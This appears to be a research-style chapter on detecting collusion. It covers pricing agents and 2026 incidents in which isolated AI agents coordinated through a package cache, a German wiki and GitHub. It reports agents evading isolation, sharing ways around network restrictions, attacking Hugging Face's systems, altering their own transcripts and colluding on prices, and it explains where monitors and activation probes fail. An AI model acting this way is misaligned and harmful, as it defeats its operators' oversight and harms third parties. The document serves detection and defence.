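The most direct check is to compare each agent's original instruction with the final result. This is easy in the experiment because the instruction names a language and the code shows which one the backend uses. It is harder if the agents have different principals, since each principal may have only its own instruction. A user who asked for Go would see that the backend was running and might not learn that it was written in Rust until somebody opened the code.

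## Signs of collusion in prices and bids

Sellers that fix prices together leave records of prices, sales and bids, and economists have long studied how to tell from such records whether sellers are competing. Counting reversals and lockouts won't find these sellers, because they have no reason to undo each other's work. Two of the cases below come from real markets, American cars in the 1950s and German petrol stations, but neither involved agents built on language models. The others are mathematical models, simulations and laboratory games.

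### Why a high price proves little

Suppose several agents sell identical boxes of gloves on a marketplace, and buyers buy 40 boxes a day at $60 each. The agents may be colluding, or gloves may cost a lot to supply. The marketplace's log contains prices and quantities, but not the sellers' costs or how many boxes would have sold at another price.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, worked out what further data would separate these explanations. Competing sellers keep supplying boxes until one more would cost as much as the price. A cartel stops sooner, because selling one more box means lowering the price of all the others. If the price that buyers will pay falls by b for each extra box, one equation covers both cases:

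P = MC + λbQ

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity, and MC is the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more box. The number λ measures market power. It is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a perfect cartel, and 1/n when n identical firms each choose their quantity independently.

A high price can therefore come from a high λ or a high marginal cost. In this invented example, the competing sellers' marginal cost rises with quantity (20 + Q), while the cartel's is always $20:

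| Demand | Competing sellers | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | 40 boxes at $60 | 40 boxes at $60 |
| P = 120 − Q | 50 boxes at $70 | 50 boxes at $70 |
| P = 140 − 2Q | 40 boxes at $60 | 30 boxes at $80 |

Between the first two rows, the price buyers will pay rises by the same amount at every quantity. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because both give Q = (a − 20)/2 for any demand of the form P = a − Q. In the last row, buyers have become less sensitive to price, perhaps because a substitute such as vinyl gloves has become expensive. The demand line pivots around the original price and quantity, so competing sellers have no reason to change their price or output, but a cartel raises its price to $80.

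*Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2024) proves that an analyst who already knows the demand curve can recover λ and the marginal cost if and only if something changes both the curve's height and its slope. Whatever changes demand must not affect the sellers' costs. If a rise in the oil price makes every kind of glove more expensive to produce, the method fails.

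Even a reliable estimate of λ doesn't show whether the sellers belong to rivals or to one company, since λ could be 1 either way.

### Screens

Fitting such a model to every market would be slow, so authorities also use simpler screens. One is the near-tie test for bid rotation in the Ohio milk auctions. Another checks for unusually steady prices, because members of a cartel have to agree on each price change and so may leave prices alone while their costs move. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the prices divided by their mean. If prices average $50 with a standard deviation of $5 one year, and $60 with a standard deviation of $1.20 the next, the coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

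Stable costs or long contracts could produce the same fall. The screen may also miss cartels of software agents, because agents that can agree on a new price in seconds have less reason to keep prices steady.

Auction screens use the bids, the bidders' names and the order of the auctions. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol, 2020) notes that studies of known cartels found bids that were less aggressive and more strongly correlated. But rivals' prices often move together for ordinary reasons. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all face higher demand during the week.

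Hespanhol's own test allows for shared changes in demand if the analyst can observe them. It uses these changes and the sellers' prices to find the payoffs under which the prices are closest to a competitive equilibrium. It then checks whether the remaining errors look like ordinary imprecision, and rejects competition if they don't. A rejection can also mean that the analyst assumed the wrong kind of demand curve.

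### What a rival does after a price cut

A cartel member can usually earn more for a while by undercutting the others, so cartels need a way to discourage this. Signs that sellers punish price cuts are therefore better evidence of collusion than high prices alone.

Experimenters can look for punishment by forcing a price cut. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues did this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method that scores each possible price and updates the scores from experience. Once the sellers had settled on high prices, the researchers made one cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. Hartline and colleagues cite later work that disputes whether such programs learn collusive strategies reliably.

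Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion* that only costly punishment, which reduces the punisher's own short-term profit, is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. Lower prices after a rival's cut are not enough to show collusion, because competing firms also respond to price cuts.

To see the difference, suppose agents A and B sell rival software licences that cost nothing to copy. In each round, each agent sells this many licences:

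12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If each agent maximises its own profit given the other's price, each charges $4 and earns $32. If they maximise their joint profit, each charges $6 and earns $36. Suppose an experimenter then forces B's price down from $6 to $5. A's most profitable response in that round is $4.25, which earns it about $36, so cutting to that price is ordinary competition. If A cuts its price to $3 instead, it earns only $33. A may be accepting the lower profit to discourage further cuts, or it may have miscalculated.

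In a live market, an operator can't force a rival's price down, but it can cut its own price at random times and watch how rivals respond. Random timing helps distinguish those responses from price cuts that all the sellers might make at once because costs fell.

Before the forced cut, while B was charging $6, A could have earned $40.50 by charging $4.50, but it stayed at $6 and earned $36. Dorner suggests looking for this kind of restraint where there is no costly punishment.

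### The regret test

Hartline and colleagues measure this restraint as regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. For a log of T rounds, the formula is:

regret = min_c max_σ (1/T) Σ_t [(σ(p_t) − c) x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) x_t(p_t)]

The seller charged price p_t in round t, and x_t(p) is the number of units it would have sold at price p, given its rivals' prices. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price the seller used, and the test looks for the most profitable rule. The seller's cost per unit is c. If the regulator knows only a range for c, the test uses the value in that range that minimizes regret.

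Suppose A's cost is zero. If A and B both charge $6 throughout, A would do best to replace $6 with $4.50. It would then earn $40.50 per round instead of $36, so its regret is $4.50 per round. If both charge $4, no replacement would help and A's regret is zero. Now suppose the regulator knows only that A's cost is between $0 and $1. The value most favourable to A is $1, at which its best price against B's $6 would be $5. A would have earned 4 × 8 = $32 per round instead of 5 × 6 = $30, so its regret is still $2 per round.

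But if a cost of $3 were plausible, $6 would be A's best price and its regret would be zero. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that pricing algorithms can pass the improved version of the test by acting as if their costs were higher. Some agents' logs would help reveal this, because an agent's instructions may state the wholesale price.

The rule replaces each price separately because sellers may know things about their customers. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller charges 0.30 to buyers it knows won't pay much and 0.66, the same as its rival, to everyone else. The seller couldn't have earned more by charging everyone a single price, so it would pass a simpler test that checks only for that. But it could have earned more by changing only the 0.66 to 0.60, which the full test detects.

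A normal log shows sales only at the price the seller charged. Hartline and colleagues estimate sales at other prices by having the seller choose prices partly at random and record the probability of each. Suppose A charges $4.50 with a probability of 5% and sells nine licences when it does. The test counts 9 / 0.05 = 180 licences for each such round and none for the others, which averages to nine per round. An agent built on a language model doesn't normally record how likely it was to choose each price, but its operator could still make it auditable by occasionally replacing its price with a random one.

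The test takes an enormous amount of data. It adds a safety margin to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice the regulator's target. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the seller tries each at least 1% of the time, and the target is 5% of the highest price. By Hartline and colleagues' formula, at 95% confidence, even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 1.7 billion rounds to pass, or more than 50 years at one price per second. They leave tests that need less data to future work. The 2025 refinement removes the requirement to try every price, but it assumes the highest regret consistent with the data.

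### Price wars inside a cartel, and high prices without one

All these tests detect prices that stay high or sellers that hold back, but a working cartel can also have price wars. Green and Porter showed this in 1984 with a model in which each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell. The price falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak, so the firms agree to compete for a fixed period whenever it drops below a certain level, and then go back to colluding.

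In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. If demand is weak enough to start a war in one month out of 20, and each war lasts four months, the cartel spends about a sixth of its time in price wars.

A log of one of these price wars could look like conflict between the sellers. A longer log may help distinguish the two, because in this model each war follows a fall in the market price, lasts for a set period and ends with a return to collusive prices. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) found a similar sequence in real car market data, which a collusive model fitted better in 1954 and 1956 and a competitive model fitted better in 1955. This is consistent with a price war within a lasting cartel, but also with a cartel that broke down and re-formed.

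Conversely, high prices followed by price cuts can occur without collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that don't communicate, care only about their current profit and never punish each other. Each firm's pricing program compares two hypotheses: that the rival's price is fixed, or that it depends on the firm's own price. The program gives more weight to whichever fits the data better.

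In the licence example, if A predicts that B will charge $4 whatever A charges, A's best price is $4. If A predicts that B will match its price exactly, A's best price is $6. The firms' prices also vary a little at random, and occasionally both rise together. When they do, each program raises its estimate of how closely its rival follows its price, and charges more. Each increase raises the other program's estimate further, and prices quickly climb close to the cartel level. Once prices stop rising, the random variations no longer match, so the estimates drop and prices fall back.

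The resulting log would have repeated periods of high prices followed by undercutting, much as in Green and Porter's cartel. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price rises are not evidence of collusion without further information, such as how the algorithm works. Forcing one firm to cut its price once might also help distinguish these programs from a cartel. The programs revise their beliefs gradually, so the other firm's price should change little at first, whereas a cartel member might punish the cut at once.

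### Testing conduct without proving agreement

The main US law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements rather than high prices. According to Dorner, courts usually require evidence of communication, partly because of a practical problem raised by Judge Stephen Breyer, who asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without considering how competitors would react. By this standard, the firms in Cho and Williams's model have probably done nothing illegal.

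Hartline and colleagues reply that a regulator could set a standard of conduct for pricing programs instead of trying to prove an agreement. Each seller would have to show from its own log that its regret was low, and it could do this whatever its rivals charged. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, similarly argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning led to them. Cho and Williams's firms would have regret while prices were high, since either could have earned more by undercutting the other. But if those periods were rare, their average regret might still be low enough to pass.

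The standard would also catch sellers that act alone. If A keeps its price at $6 only because it expects B to match any cut, A fails the regret test without having agreed to anything. Hartline and colleagues accept this and regard such behaviour as collusive. Better logs wouldn't settle whether the law should forbid it, because that is a policy question.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The data didn't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred this from the prices.

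*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, describes four markers of software use: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the local weather. For each station and marker, the researchers found the week with the sharpest change. They counted a station as a user of the software if at least two markers changed sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as expected.

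Stations that adopt software may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, so the researchers compared markets with different numbers of competitors. Stations without local competitors saw no increase in margins. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. The increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Better forecasting alone would not easily explain this pattern.

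These results depend on inferring correctly which stations used the software. An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used three markers, two of them similar to those in the final study, and classified about 30% of stations as users. It estimated that margins rose by about 9% overall and by 38% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, so the main result changed little.

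The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted. This suggests that the software was learning, since a change due to its initial settings should have appeared at once. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching cuts makes undercutting less worthwhile, but it may also be a station's best short-term response, so it isn't clearly the costly punishment that Dorner describes. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also couldn't see whether competing stations had bought the same software. If they had, the supplier might have coordinated their prices.

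### Sellers built on language models

In laboratory markets, agents built on language models often keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. In Anthropic's August 2026 pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. An investigator who can read these messages doesn't need a statistical test to establish collusion.

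In other runs, the agents had no direct channel but matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but matching alone would be weak evidence of it. Competition between sellers with identical products and costs also leads to identical prices, close to cost, and copies of one model might choose the same price independently. Anthropic doesn't report the important figure, which is how far the matched price was above 10.

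Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers to see what weakens collusion. Their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profits and "myopic" agents to value only current profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient agents | 22% |
| one patient agent, one myopic | 10% |
| two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
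| one patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| one larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| three patient agents | 36% |
| four patient agents | 11% |
| five patient agents | 3% |

Before looking at the prices, an analyst who knows the agents' models and instructions could use these results to judge how likely collusion was. But the number of agents may not have the same effect with other models or market rules, since Anthropic reports collusion in a game with up to eight agents.

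Reasoning text can help explain the prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they could provoke retaliation. When the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into the agents' reasoning, prices rose significantly. This is evidence that the reasoning affected the prices rather than just justifying them afterward.

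Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, are more doubtful about relying on such text. They tested nine models in simulated markets and measured collusion as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the licence example, sellers that earned $34 each would score (34 − 32) / (36 − 32) = 0.5. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three, they scored 0.36 and 0.27. Most of the open models scored below zero, so they earned less than competitive sellers would. Low prices in a log may therefore come from poor play rather than healthy competition. The three-seller results are rough, since each model had only six runs and Sonnet 4.5's scores varied widely.

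Lee and Park compared the influences that the agents mentioned in their reasoning with those that showed up in their prices. GPT-5's account was the most accurate, but its prices were still collusive. Checking whether an agent describes its behaviour accurately is therefore a poor way to look for collusion. But the claim in their subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion" is too strong. The Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park say that a regulator could identify this from the reasoning alone.

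There is much less evidence from live markets. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that companies had started using language models to set prices too recently for large-scale public data to exist. They mention a small shop where Anthropic let Claude set the prices, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that it was using generative AI for some domestic fares. An outsider analyzing such a market might first have to work out which sellers were using agents, as the German researchers did. It is also unclear how long a period the logs would need to cover, since margins at the petrol stations took about a year to rise but Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds.

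## Signs of collusion in messages and shared storage

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices in a private channel that the researchers had given them, so the researchers knew where to look. In the summer of 2026, agents coordinated through three services that nobody had set up for that purpose: a store of software packages, a little-used German wiki and the code-hosting site GitHub. Investigators later recovered much of what the agents had written to one another. These agents were in internal tests or training runs, and none appears to have been serving customers, so the cases are better evidence of how investigators can find such coordination than of how common it is in live use.

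### A message board in a package store

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package store, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there. Many of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its production systems.

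In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents ran without the filters, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. The company's general security alarms were still active and went off several times. When OpenAI later ran its review system on some of the transcripts, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

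Outcome data can't show whether anybody wanted agents to cooperate, but the design of this evaluation makes clear that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Their cooperation was therefore collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it, even when they were only helping one another to solve a task properly.

### Rebuilding the conversation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on a copy of the part of the store's cache that served as the main message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text.

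The researchers found the agents' messages by searching a cache of about 20 million files and directories for the prefix "zz", which agents consistently put at the start of their messages. The first message, `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, was a request for ideas from an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible. The search returned 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembly, the researchers had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, so counting raw entries would have overstated the number of items sent by a factor of about 17. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the 18.8 million entries without the prefix and found none that looked like deliberate communication.

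The prefix made the search much easier, and this was partly luck. Agents with no prior contact need a convention that unfamiliar agents can recognise, and investigators can recognise it too. Agents that had agreed on a code beforehand wouldn't need such a convention, and some hidden messages may be impossible to detect.

The next step was to match the messages to their senders. Agents chose their own names on the board and could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. Soon afterwards, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. For unsigned messages, the evidence of who wrote them was in the transcripts, which recorded the step at which an agent wrote a message. AI agents did most of the searching, but they made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch.

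The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the steps between. To estimate these, the researchers found steps where an agent saw the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They then assumed that the steps between two such readings were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 140, they would date step 120 to 14:05.

To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The test favours the method because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time nearby. Where known times were sparse, errors could be much larger, and the worst was about nine hours. An error that large can reverse the order of two messages and make a follower look like a leader.

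The researchers also had to estimate how much was missing. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these contained only about 30% of the agents' activity. For the researchers' last visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the author of each. They found the exact step for 93 and only the agent for six more.

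The researchers conclude that agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity because many have gaps. These estimates come from a sample of 100 messages, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure and from about 86% to 97% for the second. All 100 messages came from one board, so the sample doesn't cover agents that communicated only elsewhere. Scans of the transcripts found other channels, including files on outside services, but the researchers think these carried a small minority of the communication.

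Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

### What the joined records showed

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

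Most of the agents had been given tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An operator who has time to read only a few transcripts could reasonably start with the agents whose tasks may be impossible.

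Investigators can see from the board which agents claimed to be giving orders, but they need the transcripts to see whether anyone followed them. One agent took over the notes of the board's founder and assigned work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

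Transcripts can also help distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, and the practice spread. In its reasoning, the second agent described mailboxes as a new convention it might introduce, so it probably hadn't seen the first one. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox and decided to copy it. From the board alone, all of this would look like a single idea passed from agent to agent.

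Reasoning text also helped explain why agents joined the attack. An AI analyst labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted to learn about the program that scored their work, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, an investigator with only the board's messages and the list of stolen files might easily have mistaken the attack for a simple search for answers.

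### A wiki seen from outside

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, investigates the second case without access to OpenAI's records. It describes about 18,000 posts by agents that called themselves OpenAI agents. Most of the activity was on DSE, a 25-year-old German wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents answered series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question but only 65 seconds for a later one. Ready-made answers were therefore very useful. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

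The main evidence was the wiki's public edit history. The wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages its administrator had deleted, but some shorter ones are lost. The researchers didn't have the agents' instructions or reasoning text, so they worked out the tasks from what the agents wrote. They don't know whether the agents were in training or being tested.

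Some of the posts are stronger evidence than others that the agents were working together. From 24 May the agents mostly posted lists of useful links, which could have been messages to others or notes to themselves. OpenAI found that agents in its training runs began in a similar way, leaving notes in shared services as a form of memory. Other agents found the notes and realised that they were not alone. On 16 June activity on the wiki jumped, and agents began to address one another directly. On 20 June one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Two agents working independently would be very unlikely to produce that exchange.

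The total of 18,000 is a poor measure of how much the agents gained from coordinating, because agents with the same question will often post the same answer without having copied it. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* objects to counting coordination without a null model, and that objection applies here. A better test would compare agents that could have read an answer on the wiki with agents that faced the same question before anyone had posted it. If the first group answered faster and more accurately, the wiki probably helped. The test would require the agents' results, which the wiki doesn't contain.

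The edit history also does not show why the posting stopped. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped on 22 June, after posting on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only briefly in July. collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI discovered the board and probably intervened. That is plausible, but the run may simply have ended.

### Notes left for later runs

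The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described an evaluation in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs in total. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

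Most of these actions involved no cooperation between agents. But one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Agents in other runs found and used them. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by a security company, one agent reminded the others to be careful with a shared request limit.

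This coordination affects evaluation results as well as security. Evaluators usually treat separate runs as independent attempts. If a later agent succeeds because it found an earlier agent's account, its success is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, and evaluators may be counting one success twice.

The records available in the three cases differ a good deal:

| | Package store | German wiki | GitHub |
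|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | outsiders invited by OpenAI | outsiders using public data | AISI itself |
| Messages | copy of the main board | public edit history | public posts on GitHub |
| Agents' own traces | about 1,300 transcripts | none | transcripts of all 122 runs |
| Main gap | messages sent elsewhere, missing parts of transcripts | reasoning, instructions, results | what the agents believed about whether their targets were real |

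### Half a conversation in each trace

In all three cases, messages from different agents appeared together only in the shared service. An agent's own trace contains what it posted and any replies it read, but not who else read the post or why anyone replied as they did.

One exchange during the Hugging Face attack illustrates this. An agent that had gained access to an email account was considering writing to the owner of a private dataset, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent decided that the email would be social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and vetoed it. The first agent's trace shows that it asked, was refused and didn't send the email. Only the second agent's trace fully explains the refusal, but someone who read that trace alone wouldn't know whether the first agent had complied.

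Another agent agreed to run a risky experiment on its own system and promised to report the result. It never reported back, and within ten minutes the other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent. Its transcript ends right after the experiment, and someone reading thousands of traces could easily mistake that ending for an ordinary crash. The messages show that the agent knew the risk and took it at another agent's request. This is important evidence of collusion because the experiment mainly benefited the others.

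The runs at AISI were even harder to connect, because an agent could use what another had left behind without the two exchanging messages. One trace would show an agent creating accounts and leaving instructions, and another an agent finding accounts that happened to work.

A single transcript can still reveal a channel if it includes the agent's reasoning. On finding the board in the package store, one agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents (an invented total, since the published figure is only "tens of thousands") and 1,200 of them used the board. A random sample of 100 transcripts would include at least one user of the board about 98% of the time. The reader would also have to notice the relevant passage, and many of these transcripts are millions of tokens long (tokens are short pieces of text). Sampling transcripts is therefore a reasonable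 way to discover a channel, but the shared service is the better source for measuring the channel's size.

Operators can also search a shared service directly, but they need to know what normal use looks like. In a package cache, agents constantly read entries created by other agents' downloads, because the cache is there to avoid repeating them. Entries that match no known package are more suspicious, although typing errors and automated tests produce those too. The wiki had received only 20 edits in a decade, so almost any burst of edits would have stood out.

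### Early signals and who held them

Several people and organisations had evidence of coordination before the full story emerged. The dates below come from OpenAI, collusion.wiki and AISI.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who held it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | agents' first notes to one another in the package store | OpenAI's package store | more agents joined |
| about 26 May | an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | a team inside OpenAI | the board stayed in use |
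| by 19 June | agents' pages on the wiki | the wiki's administrator | the administrator deleted pages |
| 27 June | a scan of the internal network | OpenAI's on-call responders | they traced it to an evaluation that was using the store as a message board, but let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | an outage and signs of a break-in at the package store | OpenAI's incident responders | OpenAI replaced the store and resumed its tests on 7 July |
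| by 16 July | an intrusion | Hugging Face | it announced the incident publicly |
| 19 July | unusual requests linked to the package store | OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day |
| 28 July | data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic | AISI's security team | AISI stopped the runs within an hour |

OpenAI's responders had identified the message board by late June. OpenAI says that about a week later, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of how much the communication mattered. Better logging wouldn't have solved this problem, because OpenAI already had the information but it hadn't reached everyone who needed it.

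Side effects such as network scans, an outage or traffic through Tor set off most of the alarms, rather than the messages themselves. Agents that quietly exchanged answers would have caused none of these. On the wiki, agents exchanged answers openly for about a week in June, and the clearest early reaction came from an administrator who was tidying up. The administrator's deletions also led to further evidence, because an agent noticed that they were in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ".

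Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports, citing a talk by OpenAI researchers, that after the company deleted the first board, the agents re-created it by another method. The new messages had a different format, so a search designed for the old ones could have missed them.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence of the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of its own incident, and that its records contained the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies had no common trace identifier, but they could link their records through the credentials and the server name. This was possible only because the agents had left both behind and the two companies talked to each other.

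None of the agents alerted a human. When Wijk and colleagues scanned all the transcripts, they found only three to six cases of an agent even considering it.

### Colosseum: comparing plans with results

These investigations all began after agents did something they weren't supposed to do. Researchers can also create collusion in the laboratory, where they know which agents are colluding and can check which records reveal it.

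*Colosseum* (2026) is a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate on a joint task. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and a program can compute how good the combined result is. The researchers can therefore measure how far a group falls short:

regret = best possible joint score − joint score achieved

Regret here means the loss to the whole group when some members form a coalition and pursue their own goal. In the pricing test of Hartline and colleagues, it means the extra profit that one seller could have made.

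Suppose four agents share out repair jobs, and the best schedule scores 20. Two of them use a secret channel to agree to keep the easy jobs for themselves, and the group scores 14. Its regret, the gap from the best score, is 6, but some of that may be due to poor planning. If the same group scores 18 without the secret channel, then probably 2 points of the regret come from ordinary miscoordination and the other 4 from the channel. A real comparison would need many runs.

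The audit varied the agents' objectives, the methods of persuasion and which agents could talk to each other. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude when the researchers gave them a secret channel. But agents often engaged in what the researchers call "collusion on paper", where they planned in their messages to collude and then chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. As a result, the joint task suffered little.

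An analyst who searched only the messages would count such cases as successful collusion, and one who looked only at the results might see nothing wrong. The messages are still a useful warning because the same agents might follow through another time. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the transcripts show that hundreds of agents acted on what they read.

Colosseum's measure is harder to apply outside the laboratory because real tasks rarely have a known best score. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation had no joint task. An operator whose agents share a task could compare similar jobs with and without a channel between the agents, but would have to make sure the jobs were equally difficult.

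### NARCBench: reading the models' internal activity

NARCBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether collusion is visible inside the models when it isn't obvious in their messages. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers known as activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that learns a direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of behaviour. If d is the learned direction and a_j the activations of agent j, then the agent's score is

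s_j = d · a_j

and a higher score means that the agent looks more like the colluding agents from which the probe learned.

Each test has four agents. In the collusive version, two have instructions or a motive to collude and the other two don't know about it; in the control version, all four are honest. The probes were trained on 50 committee discussions from 17 fields, such as medical ethics and investment, then tested without further training on six other kinds of task, including code review with saboteurs and stock manipulation. A last test used blackjack, where one agent counted cards and secretly passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

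Since collusion involves a group, the researchers tried five ways of combining information from the four agents. The simplest takes the highest score. Another takes the gap between the two highest scores and the two lowest. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the learned direction.

They report results as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

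| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Committee discussions, on fields left out of training | 1.00 for all five methods |
| Six other kinds of task | 0.84 for the best method |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | 0.90 to 1.00 |

In the blackjack test, a language model watching the table couldn't tell collusion from normal play, so the activations provided information that the visible text didn't. But no method was best on every task. Comparing the agents' activations scored a perfect 1.00 in blackjack but only 0.54 on the six other tasks.

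The probes may have been detecting differences in the prompts instead of collusion. To reduce this risk, the researchers varied the agents' names and instructions and made some honest agents forceful or opinionated. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored 0.49, about what chance would give. The main probes' drop from 1.00 to 0.84 on new tasks suggests that they had still learned some features specific to the training discussions.

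A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 would also produce many false alarms if collusion is rare. If the scores of collusive and honest groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of honest groups would catch about 71% of collusive ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. If one group in 100 is colluding, only about 3.5% of the flagged groups would be colluding.

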